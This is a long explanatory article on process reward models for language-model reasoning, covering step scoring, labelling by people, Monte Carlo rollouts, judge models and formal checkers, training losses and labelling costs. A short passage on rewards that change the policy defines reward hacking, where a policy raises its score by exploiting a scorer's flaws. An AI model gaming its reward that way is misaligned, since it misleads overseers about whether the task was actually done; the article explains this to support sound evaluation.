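# Process reward models supervised by judge models and verifiers: cost, reliability and reward hacking

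## What a process reward model does

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a language model's written reasoning, whereas an outcome-based scorer gives one score to the whole response. Researchers use step scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide the search for one, and to train the language model that writes them. Much of the work concerns mathematics, where final answers are easy to check and people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

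### One score at the end

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The model therefore writes a worked solution line by line, basing each line on the problem and the lines already written, which it can't erase. By convention, each line or paragraph counts as one step. The model whose reasoning is scored is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next step.

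It takes the least work to grade such a solution by its last line alone. An outcome reward is a single score for a whole response, usually based on whether the final answer is correct. It is called a verifiable reward when a program computes it by comparing the answer with a known correct one.

Suppose a nine-step solution fails because of an error in step six. Its outcome reward of 0 applies equally to the five correct steps before the error and to the error itself. Working out which step caused the failure is the credit assignment problem. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it is most severe on hard problems, because most attempts at them contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information.

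A right answer can also mislead, because the solution behind it may contain a wrong step. To build *ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models, including many that reached the right answer. Of the right-answer solutions, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8 percent on the hardest set, which was olympiad level. These rates are for 2024 models, but they rose with problem difficulty for every model in the sample.

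A PRM replaces the single mark with a series of them. In the notation of Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, it is a function

r(c_t | problem, steps 1 to t),

where c_t is 1 if step t is correct and 0 if it is not. The PRM reads the problem and the solution up to step t and returns a probability for each value of c_t. The score of a step is the probability that c_t equals 1. Steps after t play no part in it. Builders typically start from an ordinary language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a score at the end of each step, so that a single pass over a solution yields all its scores.

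### Origins

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, both kinds led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but the reasoning differed more. Reinforcement learning directly on final answers, starting from a model that had seen only a few examples, left a wrong step in 12.4 percent of right-answer solutions at best, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. Their PRM learned from human labels on only 1,560 solutions. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, with about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the competition-level MATH dataset. Their PRM chose correct solutions more often than an outcome-trained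 scorer did. Because the two scorers had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. They tested the PRM only for choosing among solutions and did not train the solution-writing model against it, so their result doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from the scores.

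### Correct, or likely to succeed

"The score of a step" can mean two different things. For example, suppose a policy is asked what percentage of the 64 pupils in a school year play chess if 16 of them do, and it writes three steps. The scores are made up, but each column shows roughly what a good scorer of its kind would give.

| Step | Text | Probability that the step is correct | Probability of a right final answer from here |
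|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share is 16/64. | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, leaving 1/4. | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1/4 is 25 percent, so the answer is 25. | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Cancelling digits is invalid. The same method also wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. Here it happens to give the right value, so the outcome reward is 1 and the chance of success rises at the bad step.

A correct step can also lead to a wrong answer. If the policy had opened with "48 of the 64 pupils do not play", the step would be true, but the solution would still need a subtraction at the end. If the policy omits that subtraction one time in five, the chance of success is 0.8.

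*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name PRM for models that score whether a step is correct, and calls models that score the chance of reaching the right answer value models. Others use "PRM" for both. A step's correctness depends on the step and what precedes it, while the chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. A strong policy can recover from mistakes that a weak one can't, so the same step can have two different values. What a PRM scores depends on its training labels. People and judge models label correctness, while Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of success by counting how many sampled continuations (rollouts) from a step reach the right answer.

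A step can be correct on its own but depend on an earlier mistake, as step 3 above does. Uesato and colleagues labelled whether all the steps *so far* were correct, which would make step 3 wrong. Later work mostly avoids having to label such steps. In PRM800K, the labels used for training stop at the first mistake, and the task in ProcessBench is only to find the first mistake.

### Choosing and searching

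The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a problem and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. With 100 responses per question, Lightman and colleagues got 72.9 percent of recent science and mathematics exam questions right using their PRM, 63.8 percent using the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3 percent by taking the most common answer.

This requires one number per solution, and there are several ways to get it. For the correctness scores 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90:

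- The product is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0855.
- The minimum is 0.10.
- The last-step score is 0.90.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. With scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, the chance that the first error is at step 1 is 0.05, at step 2 it is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and at step 3 it is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0095. The remaining 0.0855 is the chance of no error. The product is mildly biased against long solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.77 and ten to about 0.60. The minimum avoids this by scoring a solution by its worst step. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the choice hardly mattered. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the product picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of problems and the minimum for 77.6 percent.

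Multiplying step scores makes little sense when each one already estimates how likely the whole solution is to succeed from that point. The last score is based on the most text. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on labels from people or judge models.

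A PRM can also guide a search before a solution is finished. The policy proposes several candidate next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the best. Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once. The ambiguity in step scores matters here too, because the search should continue the most promising partial solutions, and a correct step may not lead to a correct answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) raises this objection to scorers built to judge complete solutions. Scoring earlier does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues chose among candidates after every step, final-answer error was one to two percent higher than when they chose among complete solutions.

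### Rewards that change the policy

Unlike selection and search, reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy samples several responses to a problem, a scorer assigns rewards, and a policy-gradient update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-reward responses more probable and those in low-reward responses less probable. The policy sees no examples of better solutions, so the update only shifts probability among responses it already produces at least occasionally.

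A reward of 1 isn't useful for training if the policy always solves the problem. How strongly each response changes the policy therefore depends on the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than some baseline. One common baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. If one response in four is right, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the responses don't change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, does nearly the same, but it subtracts the whole group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

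With an outcome reward alone, this method gives every token in a response the same advantage. With step rewards, the advantage can vary between steps because each step gets its own return. This is normally the sum of the step's reward and all later ones, with later rewards sometimes shrunk by a discount factor. Without a discount, the chess solution's correctness scores give returns of 1.95, 1.00 and 0.90. Before any baseline is subtracted, the bogus cancellation has a higher return than the sound step after it, because its return also includes that later step's reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace training failures to this summing and replace the sum with the minimum of the future rewards.

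Most such training with a learned reward also includes a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for it is distrust of the reward. A learned scorer has errors, and a policy free to go anywhere may find them. The penalty makes it costly to drift far from ordinary text. It does not repair the scorer, and some recent training recipes leave it out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

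Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer without doing the intended task better. A rising reward curve is therefore not enough to show that the policy has improved. Checking for improvement requires a measure outside the training reward, such as accuracy on new problems.

Partly for this reason, the evidence for PRMs is weaker in training than in selection. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRMs often beat outcome scorers at choosing among solutions, but that outcome rewards can do better in reinforcement learning.

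### Three kinds of scorer

"Verifier" is the general word for anything that decides correctness, and it covers tools with different weaknesses. A checker is a program that tests an answer or a step by fixed rules, by execution or by formal proof. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A PRM learns from labels to score steps, and the labels may come from a checker or a judge model.

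| Scorer | Before the policy trains | While the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Tests steps, or the final answers of rollouts, to make step labels | Gives verifiable rewards |
| Judge model | Reads solutions and labels their steps | Grades the policy's responses directly |
| Trained PRM | Learns from the labels | Gives step rewards |

The same judge model can affect a policy in two ways. It can label the data used to train a PRM, as when Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model label the steps of some 860,000 solutions. The PRM can then inherit the judge's mistakes even though the judge never grades the policy's responses. The judge can also give rewards directly during the policy's training, in which case it has to grade every new response and the policy adapts to the judge itself.

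PRMs and judge models overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output only a number, from generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step and then score it. A generative PRM is in effect a judge model trained to grade steps.

### Measuring a step scorer

ProcessBench is the usual benchmark for step scorers. It contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error or found none. The scorer has to identify the first wrong step or classify the solution as correct. A PRM outputs probabilities, so the tester picks a threshold and takes the first step that falls below it as the predicted error. The benchmark ignores steps after the first error because their correctness is debatable. For example, a solution might derive x = 2 when x should be 3, then do valid algebra with the wrong value.

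ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds exactly the right step and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 53.1 and 95.3 percent on the grade-school part, for an F1 of 68.2. The plain average would be 74.2, but the harmonic mean is lower whenever the two accuracies differ. A scorer that passes everything gets 0 on flawed solutions and 100 on correct ones, so its F1 is zero.

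The metric also favors scores that measure whether a step is correct over scores that predict whether the final answer will be correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the correctness scores for the chess problem rightly flag step 2. The success scores never fall below 0.90, so a scorer that produced them would accept the solution and be marked wrong, however well it predicted the final answer.

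## How step labels are produced

Every labelling procedure starts with a problem, a solution from a language model, and a rule for splitting the solution into steps. Most rules follow the layout of the text. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to start each step on a new line, while Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. The procedure then gives each step a label, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The labels can come from four sources.

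| Source | What the label records | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| People | An annotator's judgement of the step | Annotators who can follow the subject |
| Rollouts | Whether a particular model can still reach the right answer | A known final answer, and a model that sometimes finds it |
| Judge model | Another model's judgement of the step | A judge that is competent in the subject |
| Checker | Whether the step passes a proof check or a test | Steps in a formal language, or code that runs |

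### People

For PRM800K, annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a correct step that depends on a computation too laborious to check. The neutral label let the team postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. They later got their best results by counting neutral steps as correct.

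Annotators saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method. In an early phase, which produced about 5 percent of the labels, they judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow because many solutions contained long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. In the main phase, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative.

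Lightman and colleagues also selected which solutions to show annotators. Because an obvious mistake teaches a PRM little, they picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, which meant the PRM had mis-scored at least one step in each. They did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. In a simulation with a large PRM in place of the annotators, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution. It also skewed the data toward wrong answers. Only 13 percent of the solutions from the main phase reach the right answer, although 74 percent of their steps are correct.

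To qualify for the main phase, annotators had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. More test questions, mixed into the main work, identified annotators whose work had worsened. But even experts often disagree about steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that ProcessBench discarded 30 percent of its annotated solutions because agreement was too low.

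### Monte Carlo labels

The best-known method for labelling steps without annotators comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimate it as follows:

1. Take the problem and the solution up to step t.
2. Sample K rollouts from that point with a language model, which they call the completer.
3. Compare each rollout's final answer with the known correct one, and count the successes, s.
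4. Set the soft label to s/K, or set the hard label to 1 if s is at least 1 and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, K is 8, and the completer is a weak model. The counts in this example are invented.

| Latest step | Is it correct? | Rollouts that reach 5,050 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. Each pair adds up to 101. | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
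| (After the pairing) There are 100 such pairs. | No, there are 50 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| (As a different opening) The running totals start 1, 3, 6, 10. | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

One step has the wrong number of pairs, but three rollouts correct the mistake by halving the total. The other step has the right running totals, but every rollout from it keeps adding numbers one at a time and makes an error before reaching 100. The hard label is therefore wrong for both steps, and the soft label is higher for the incorrect step than for the correct one. Soft labels also fail when a mistake happens to lead to the right answer. In the chess problem, nearly every rollout succeeds after the invalid cancellation, so that step gets a high soft label.

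The hard label also depends heavily on K. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

One way to label a step is to have a model, the completer, finish the solution from that step K times, and to give the step a 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer and a 0 otherwise. If each completion independently succeeds with probability p, the step gets a 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For K = 8, this is 0.34 when p is 0.05, 0.57 when p is 0.1, and 0.996 when p is 0.5. Many correct steps therefore get a 0 on problems the completer rarely solves, and almost every wrong step gets a 1 on problems where it can repair most mistakes.

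More rollouts make it more likely that one succeeds by luck, so they can make hard labels less accurate. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school solutions by hand and compared these labels with automatic ones. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86 percent accurate. As the number of rollouts increased, hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Extra rollouts make a soft label more precise, but only as an estimate of the chance of success. At p = 0.5, its standard error is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.09 with 32.

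For the dataset, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions using a 7-billion-parameter completer with K = 8. They trained on the hard labels, mainly for convenience.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a stricter rule to reasoning about software tests. A step counts as positive only if its success rate is high enough relative to the rate just before it. If there is no earlier rate, or it is zero, at least half the rollouts must succeed. In the example above, the false count of pairs cuts the success rate from 1 to 0.375, so a relative threshold of 0.5 would label it wrong. The running totals would still get a 0. Researchers checked 450 of the paper's labels by hand and corrected 46.

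### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Testing each step of an M-step solution with K rollouts takes about K × M rollouts in total. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which needs fewer rollouts because it looks only for the first error and finds it by binary search.

For an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer, OmegaPRM starts in the middle and samples rollouts from the end of step 4. If at least one succeeds, it treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and searches the second half. It then tests step 6, where some rollouts again succeed, and step 7, where none do. It therefore labels step 7 as the first error after three tests, or 24 rollouts with K = 8 per test. Testing the steps in order would have taken seven tests and 56 rollouts. The number of rollouts grows with K log M,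 where M is the number of steps, so the reduction is larger for longer solutions.

The search assumes that some rollout succeeds after every correct step and that none succeeds after a wrong one. If the mistake is in step 3 but one rollout from step 4 corrects it, the search moves to the second half of the solution and marks a later step as the mistake.

OmegaPRM saves more work by keeping its rollouts. Each one is a complete solution with a known result, so a failed rollout can be searched for its own first error. The method stores everything in a tree, where each node is a partial solution along with the share of rollouts from it that succeeded. To decide which rollout to search next, it gives each a value:

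Q = α^(1 − share of successes at the starting node) × β^(length / L).

With the published settings (α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens), a 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its starting node succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The formula favours failed rollouts from points where the model usually succeeds, for much the same reason that Lightman and colleagues showed annotators convincing wrong solutions. A separate bonus for rarely visited nodes spreads the search across the tree.

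Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM, compared with 200,000 from testing every step on the same computing budget. They divided each solution into about 16 pieces by length, hypothesizing that a PRM doesn't need meaningful step boundaries. They also removed questions that were too easy or too hard for the model, to reduce label noise. OmegaPRM needs a known answer to every question, which rules out most open-ended tasks.

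### Judge models

A judge model assesses the step itself, so it can work without a known answer. Zhang and colleagues give the judge the problem and the solution, with numbered tags around each paragraph. They instruct it to analyse the paragraphs in order, recalculating where appropriate, and then conclude with "Correct" or "Incorrect". If the judge finds an error, it should explain the error, skip the remaining paragraphs and conclude "Incorrect".

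This format makes the reply easy to parse. If the conclusion is "Incorrect" and the last analysis concerns paragraph 3, paragraphs 1 and 2 get a 1, paragraph 3 gets a 0, and later paragraphs get no label. If the conclusion is "Correct", every paragraph gets a 1. The verdict has to come after the analysis in order to draw on it.

Another way to get a verdict is to read it from token probabilities. The prompt asks whether a step is correct, and the program looks up the raw scores, called logits, that the judge assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives the usual formula:

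r = e^(q_yes) / (e^(q_yes) + e^(q_no)),

where q_yes and q_no are the two logits. If they are 2.0 and 0.5, then r is 0.82. This gives a graded score where a written verdict gives only a 1 or a 0, and it works with or without a written critique first. But 0.82 measures how strongly the judge leans towards "yes". It doesn't follow that 82 percent of steps with this score are correct.

The criteria in the judge's prompt determine what the labels measure. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, labels a step "GOOD" if it is correct, easy to verify, suited to its context and a sensible way forward. A correct step that adds little is "OK". These categories resemble the positive and neutral labels of PRM800K. A step that corrects an earlier mistake can also be "GOOD", so the criteria can still be applied after an error. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a judge to separately label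 the search queries, reasoning and answers of systems that answer questions by searching documents. The judge labels a reasoning step partly by whether it adds "new useful information", a vaguer standard on which a stronger model's labels often differed from the judge's.

A reference solution can make the judge's task easier. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, gives the judge both the model's solution and a reference one. For each step, the judge identifies the relevant parts of the reference, the question or the other steps, explains whether the step is right, and then labels it. One step may correspond to several reference steps, since the model may have merged or split them. The judge labels all steps in a single reply and can be the same model that wrote the solution. However, the method needs good worked solutions, not just final answers.

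Judges are especially useful where rollouts are impractical. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train PRMs for qualities that no program can check, such as how engaging a response is. When rollouts are easy to generate, they sample several from a step, have a judge grade each complete response, and label the step positive if more than half pass. In a tutoring conversation, a rollout would need replies from a real student, so the judge grades the conversation so far instead, which takes less compute but gives noisier labels. In both cases, they first calibrate the judge against a few human ratings.

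### Checkers

For some tasks, a program can check each step. Kamoi and colleagues built FoVer, which trains a PRM on labels from two such programs. Z3 determines whether a logical formula can be true, and Isabelle checks formal proofs.

Their simplest example has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to show that C is true, and a model writes two steps:

1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
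2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

To test a step, the checker looks for a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. For step 1 the formula is

A ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬B,

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". No choice of true and false values satisfies it, so the step is correct. For step 2 the formula is

B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C.

The step infers C from B and "A implies B", but both can be true when C is false, so the step is wrong. The model needed to cite "B implies C" instead. C does follow from the original premises, so a check on only the final conclusion would have passed this solution.

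The FoVer dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, of which half are incorrect. Z3 labelled the half that comes from logic problems, and Isabelle labelled the rest, which come from formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. Language models wrote all the solutions in formal notation, and Kamoi and colleagues resampled each solution until its format was valid.

Step-level proof checking therefore suits formal logic, formal theorem proving, and mathematics simple enough to translate reliably. Most reasoning that PRMs have to score is in ordinary language, so FoVer trains the PRM on formal steps and then uses it to score informal ones. This improved the PRM's choice of solutions on average, but it may also have made the PRM too strict. After the training, it gave 0.68 to a step that harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44, while the same model had given 1.00 before.

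*LeanPRM* (2026) instead translates each informal step into a line of Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step by whether Lean accepts the line. The label therefore depends on the translation as well as the reasoning. One solution correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the step was marked wrong because the Lean line cited the library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept. A wrong step can also be marked correct if Lean accepts a line that means something different from the original sentence.

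Sometimes the model's task is to write formal text. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) concerns models that translate mathematics into Lean, and uses the compiler's feedback to locate the first error. Code that compiles may still not be a faithful translation.

Running code can play a similar role in programming. Zheng and colleagues describe CodePRM, which combines tree search with the results of running code. An unfinished program often can't be run meaningfully, so testing an early step usually means completing the program first. These labels share the weakness of Monte Carlo labels, because a later step can repair an earlier mistake. They also depend on good tests.

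### From labels to a trained PRM

Training a PRM on these labels is a standard classification task. In Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, two small layers take the place of the next-token layer and output one number, z_t, at the last token of step t. The sigmoid function turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

r_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

Other developers keep the next-token layer and train the model to predict a label token after each step. For example, Wang and colleagues reserve one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". The step's score is the probability of the favourable token.

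For labels of 0 or 1, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)],

where y_t is the label of step t and the sum runs from step 1 to step T. T is the first wrong step or, if there is none, the last step. In the chess solution, step 1 has the label 1 and step 2 has the label 0. With scores of 0.95 and 0.10, the loss is −ln 0.95 − ln 0.90 = 0.157. If the PRM had scored the bogus cancellation at 0.90, the loss would be 2.354. The slope of the loss with respect to z_t is r_t − y_t, so training corrects confident mistakes the most.

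When the solution contains an error, all labels before T are 1 and the label at T is 0. The loss then simplifies to

L = −log[r_1 × r_2 × … × r_(T−1) × (1 − r_T)].

The expression in brackets is the probability the PRM assigns to the first error being at step T. For the chess solution it is 0.855, and −ln 0.855 is again 0.157. Minimising the loss therefore trains the PRM to locate the first error.

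The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a step's score equals its average label, so different kinds of labels produce different scorers. Human labels move the score towards the chance that an annotator would accept the step, soft Monte Carlo labels towards the completer's success rate p, and hard Monte Carlo labels towards 1 − (1 − p)^K, the chance that at least one of K rollouts succeeds. For soft labels, Zhang and colleagues use the squared error (r_t − y_t)², which is also lowest at the average label.

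Some training targets combine both meanings. On mathematics problems, Shen and colleagues take a reward for step t itself and add γ^(n−t) if a rollout ending at step n reaches the right answer. They average this sum over several rollouts. Because γ is between 0 and 1, a right answer adds less the later it comes.

Builders usually leave out steps after the first error, such as the last step of the chess solution, because it is unclear how to label them. Zhang and colleagues removed such steps to avoid confusing the model. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake to keep labelling costs down and to simplify the comparison with outcome labels, since the step labels for a wrong solution then added only the location of the first mistake. Leaving out these steps means the PRM gets no training on text that follows a mistake, although it has to score such text when ranking complete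 solutions.

Some methods label the steps after an error instead of dropping them. *AutoPRM* (2024) and *LeanPRM* label them all as wrong, which trains the PRM to judge whether the whole solution so far is sound. *FoVer* tests each step independently, so a valid step after an error can still count as correct. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, also labels later steps separately. For example, a wrong incubation temperature in one instruction need not make the next instruction wrong.

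## What step-level supervision costs

Developers pay for step-level supervision at up to three points: labelling data and training a PRM, scoring every response the policy writes during training, and collecting new labels if the policy changes so much that the scorer no longer scores it reliably. Methods divide these costs differently. Prompting a judge model, for example, requires no labelled data, but the developer pays for a judge call on every response.

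### Paying people

*ExpertQA* (2023) offers a rough guide to the price of human step labels. It paid people with training and work experience in a field $15 an hour to assess answers to questions from that field. Each answer took 13.83 minutes on average, or about $3.46. At that rate, reading each of PRM800K's 75,000 solutions once would cost about $260,000. The comparison is loose because those specialists were checking facts and evidence, not mathematical steps.

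Quality control multiplies the price of human labels. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), at least three people read each solution, although they could stop at the first wrong step. Three readings of PRM800K would cost about $780,000. Developers also pay for work they can't use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models at telling whether "they" means one person or several. Its crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their price for usable examples.

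### Paying for rollouts

The computing needed for Monte Carlo labels is a simple product:

tokens = problems × responses per problem × steps per response × K × tokens per rollout.

Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems, sampled 6 to 8 responses to each, and ran 8 rollouts per step. Assume 7 responses per problem and 10 steps per response. The number of rollouts is then

500,000 × 7 × 10 × 8 = 280 million.

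This is an upper limit, because a developer can stop working on a response at the first step from which every rollout fails.

Rollouts from later steps are shorter because less of the solution remains. If each step takes 60 tokens (another assumption), a rollout from the end of step 1 has nine steps to write, and one from the end of step 9 has only one. The average over the ten positions is 4.5 steps, or 270 tokens, which gives a total of 75.6 billion tokens. For a response with M steps of ℓ tokens each, the rollouts take

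K × ℓ × M(M − 1)/2

tokens. That is 21,600 tokens for 10 steps and 91,200 for 20, so doubling the length of the reasoning more than quadruples the cost. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, reject rollout scoring partly because it scales so badly with length.

A separate estimate suggests that these assumptions are reasonable. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* that labelling the data for Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM took more than 2^34 (about 17 billion) generated tokens. They assume 860,000 responses, with both rollout and judge labels. At 21,600 tokens per response, the rollouts alone for that many responses would take 18.6 billion tokens.

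*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) assumes a price of $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens for a small open model that researchers run themselves. At those prices, 75.6 billion tokens cost between $3,800 and $18,900. The true cost depends on the completer. Zhang and colleagues used models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones need far more computing per token.

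Doubling K doubles the computing required but reduces the standard error of a soft label by only about 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that the extra computing may not be worth it.

### Paying for a judge

A judge model can label a whole response in one call, so the same dataset needs 3.5 million calls instead of 280 million rollouts. But the judge has to write out its analysis, which can be long if it is a reasoning model. Duan and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to label 563,030 responses, and put their labelling cost at 6 percent of the cost for Zhang and colleagues' PRM. Their labelling took about 1 billion tokens, or roughly 1,800 per response. At 2,000 tokens per call, a judge would write 7 billion tokens to label all 3.5 million responses, less than a tenth of what the rollouts require.

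Commercial judges cost much more per token. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to find the first wrong step in solutions from four benchmarks, including ProcessBench. This cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 solutions in October 2026, depending on the benchmark.

| Way to label 3.5 million responses | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
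|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted judge, 2,000 tokens per call | 7 billion tokens | $350 to $1,750 |
| Self-hosted rollouts, K = 8 | 75.6 billion tokens | $3,800 to $18,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one call per response | 3.5 million calls | $37,000 to $95,000 |
| One specialist per response, at *ExpertQA* rates | 807,000 hours | $12.1 million |

The choice of model can affect cost more than the number of calls does. One call to Claude Sonnet 5 costs several times as much as the 80 rollouts the rollout method uses. The self-hosted rows use the same token prices for models of any size, so they probably understate the cost of a large judge relative to a small completer.

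Keeping only the responses on which two kinds of label agree costs more per response kept than the two labels combined, because the discarded responses must be labelled too. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 responses with both rollouts and a judge, and kept the roughly 350,000 where the two agreed on the location of the error. They therefore labelled nearly two and a half responses both ways for each one they kept.

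### Labelling fewer responses

Labeling a response adds little if the PRM already scores it confidently, so ActPRM, by Duan and colleagues, skips such responses. It puts many small scoring layers on top of one shared model. The layers start from different random values, so their scores differ most where the training data constrains them least. ActPRM computes the mean and standard deviation of these scores at every step up to the first predicted error. It sends the response to the judge if, at any of those steps, the mean is between 0.05 and 0.95 or the standard deviation exceeds 0.005.

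In a test on 100,000 responses, ActPRM needed only half the labels to match the ProcessBench F1 of a PRM trained on all of them. ActPRM then filtered 1,061,763 new responses and sent 563,030 to the judge, avoiding 47 percent of the labeling. The resulting PRM reached an average F1 of 75.0. Selection still requires generating every response and running the PRM on each one.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) saves computing by running rollouts on only some responses. It samples 64 or 128 responses to each problem and uses the share of right answers to estimate how well the model handles the problem. Only wrong-answer responses to problems that the model handles well get rollouts at each step. Right-answer responses to those problems enter the dataset with every step labelled correct and none checked, so any flawed steps in them are mislabelled. Ding and colleagues report that the method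 takes 6 percent of the computing that ordinary rollout labelling requires. Their first 101,000 samples, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took 174.4 GPU-hours, and the full set of 197,000 took 374.5.

With OmegaPRM's binary search, a ten-step response needs at most four tests, or 32 rollouts instead of 80. For the 3.5 million responses above, the upper limit would fall from 280 million rollouts to 112 million.

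### Scoring while the policy trains

A reinforcement learning run needs fewer step scores than a large labelling project, but it needs them immediately. A run with 500 updates, 64 problems per update and 8 responses per problem produces 256,000 responses. At 10 steps per response, it needs about 2.6 million step scores.

A trained PRM takes little compute here because it scores all ten steps in one pass. Under the same assumptions, the policy's responses are 600 tokens long. A judge that writes 2,000 tokens per response generates over three times as much text as the policy, and fresh rollouts from every step would take 21,600 tokens per response, or 36 times the policy's output. Training a PRM on rollout labels moves most of that computation to before the run.

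At the prices Fan and colleagues paid, one Claude Sonnet 5 call per response would cost between $2,700 and $7,000 for the run. Judging each step in a separate call would cost more, because the judge has to reread the earlier steps every time. Ten calls would read 3,300 tokens of solution text, compared with 600 for a single call.

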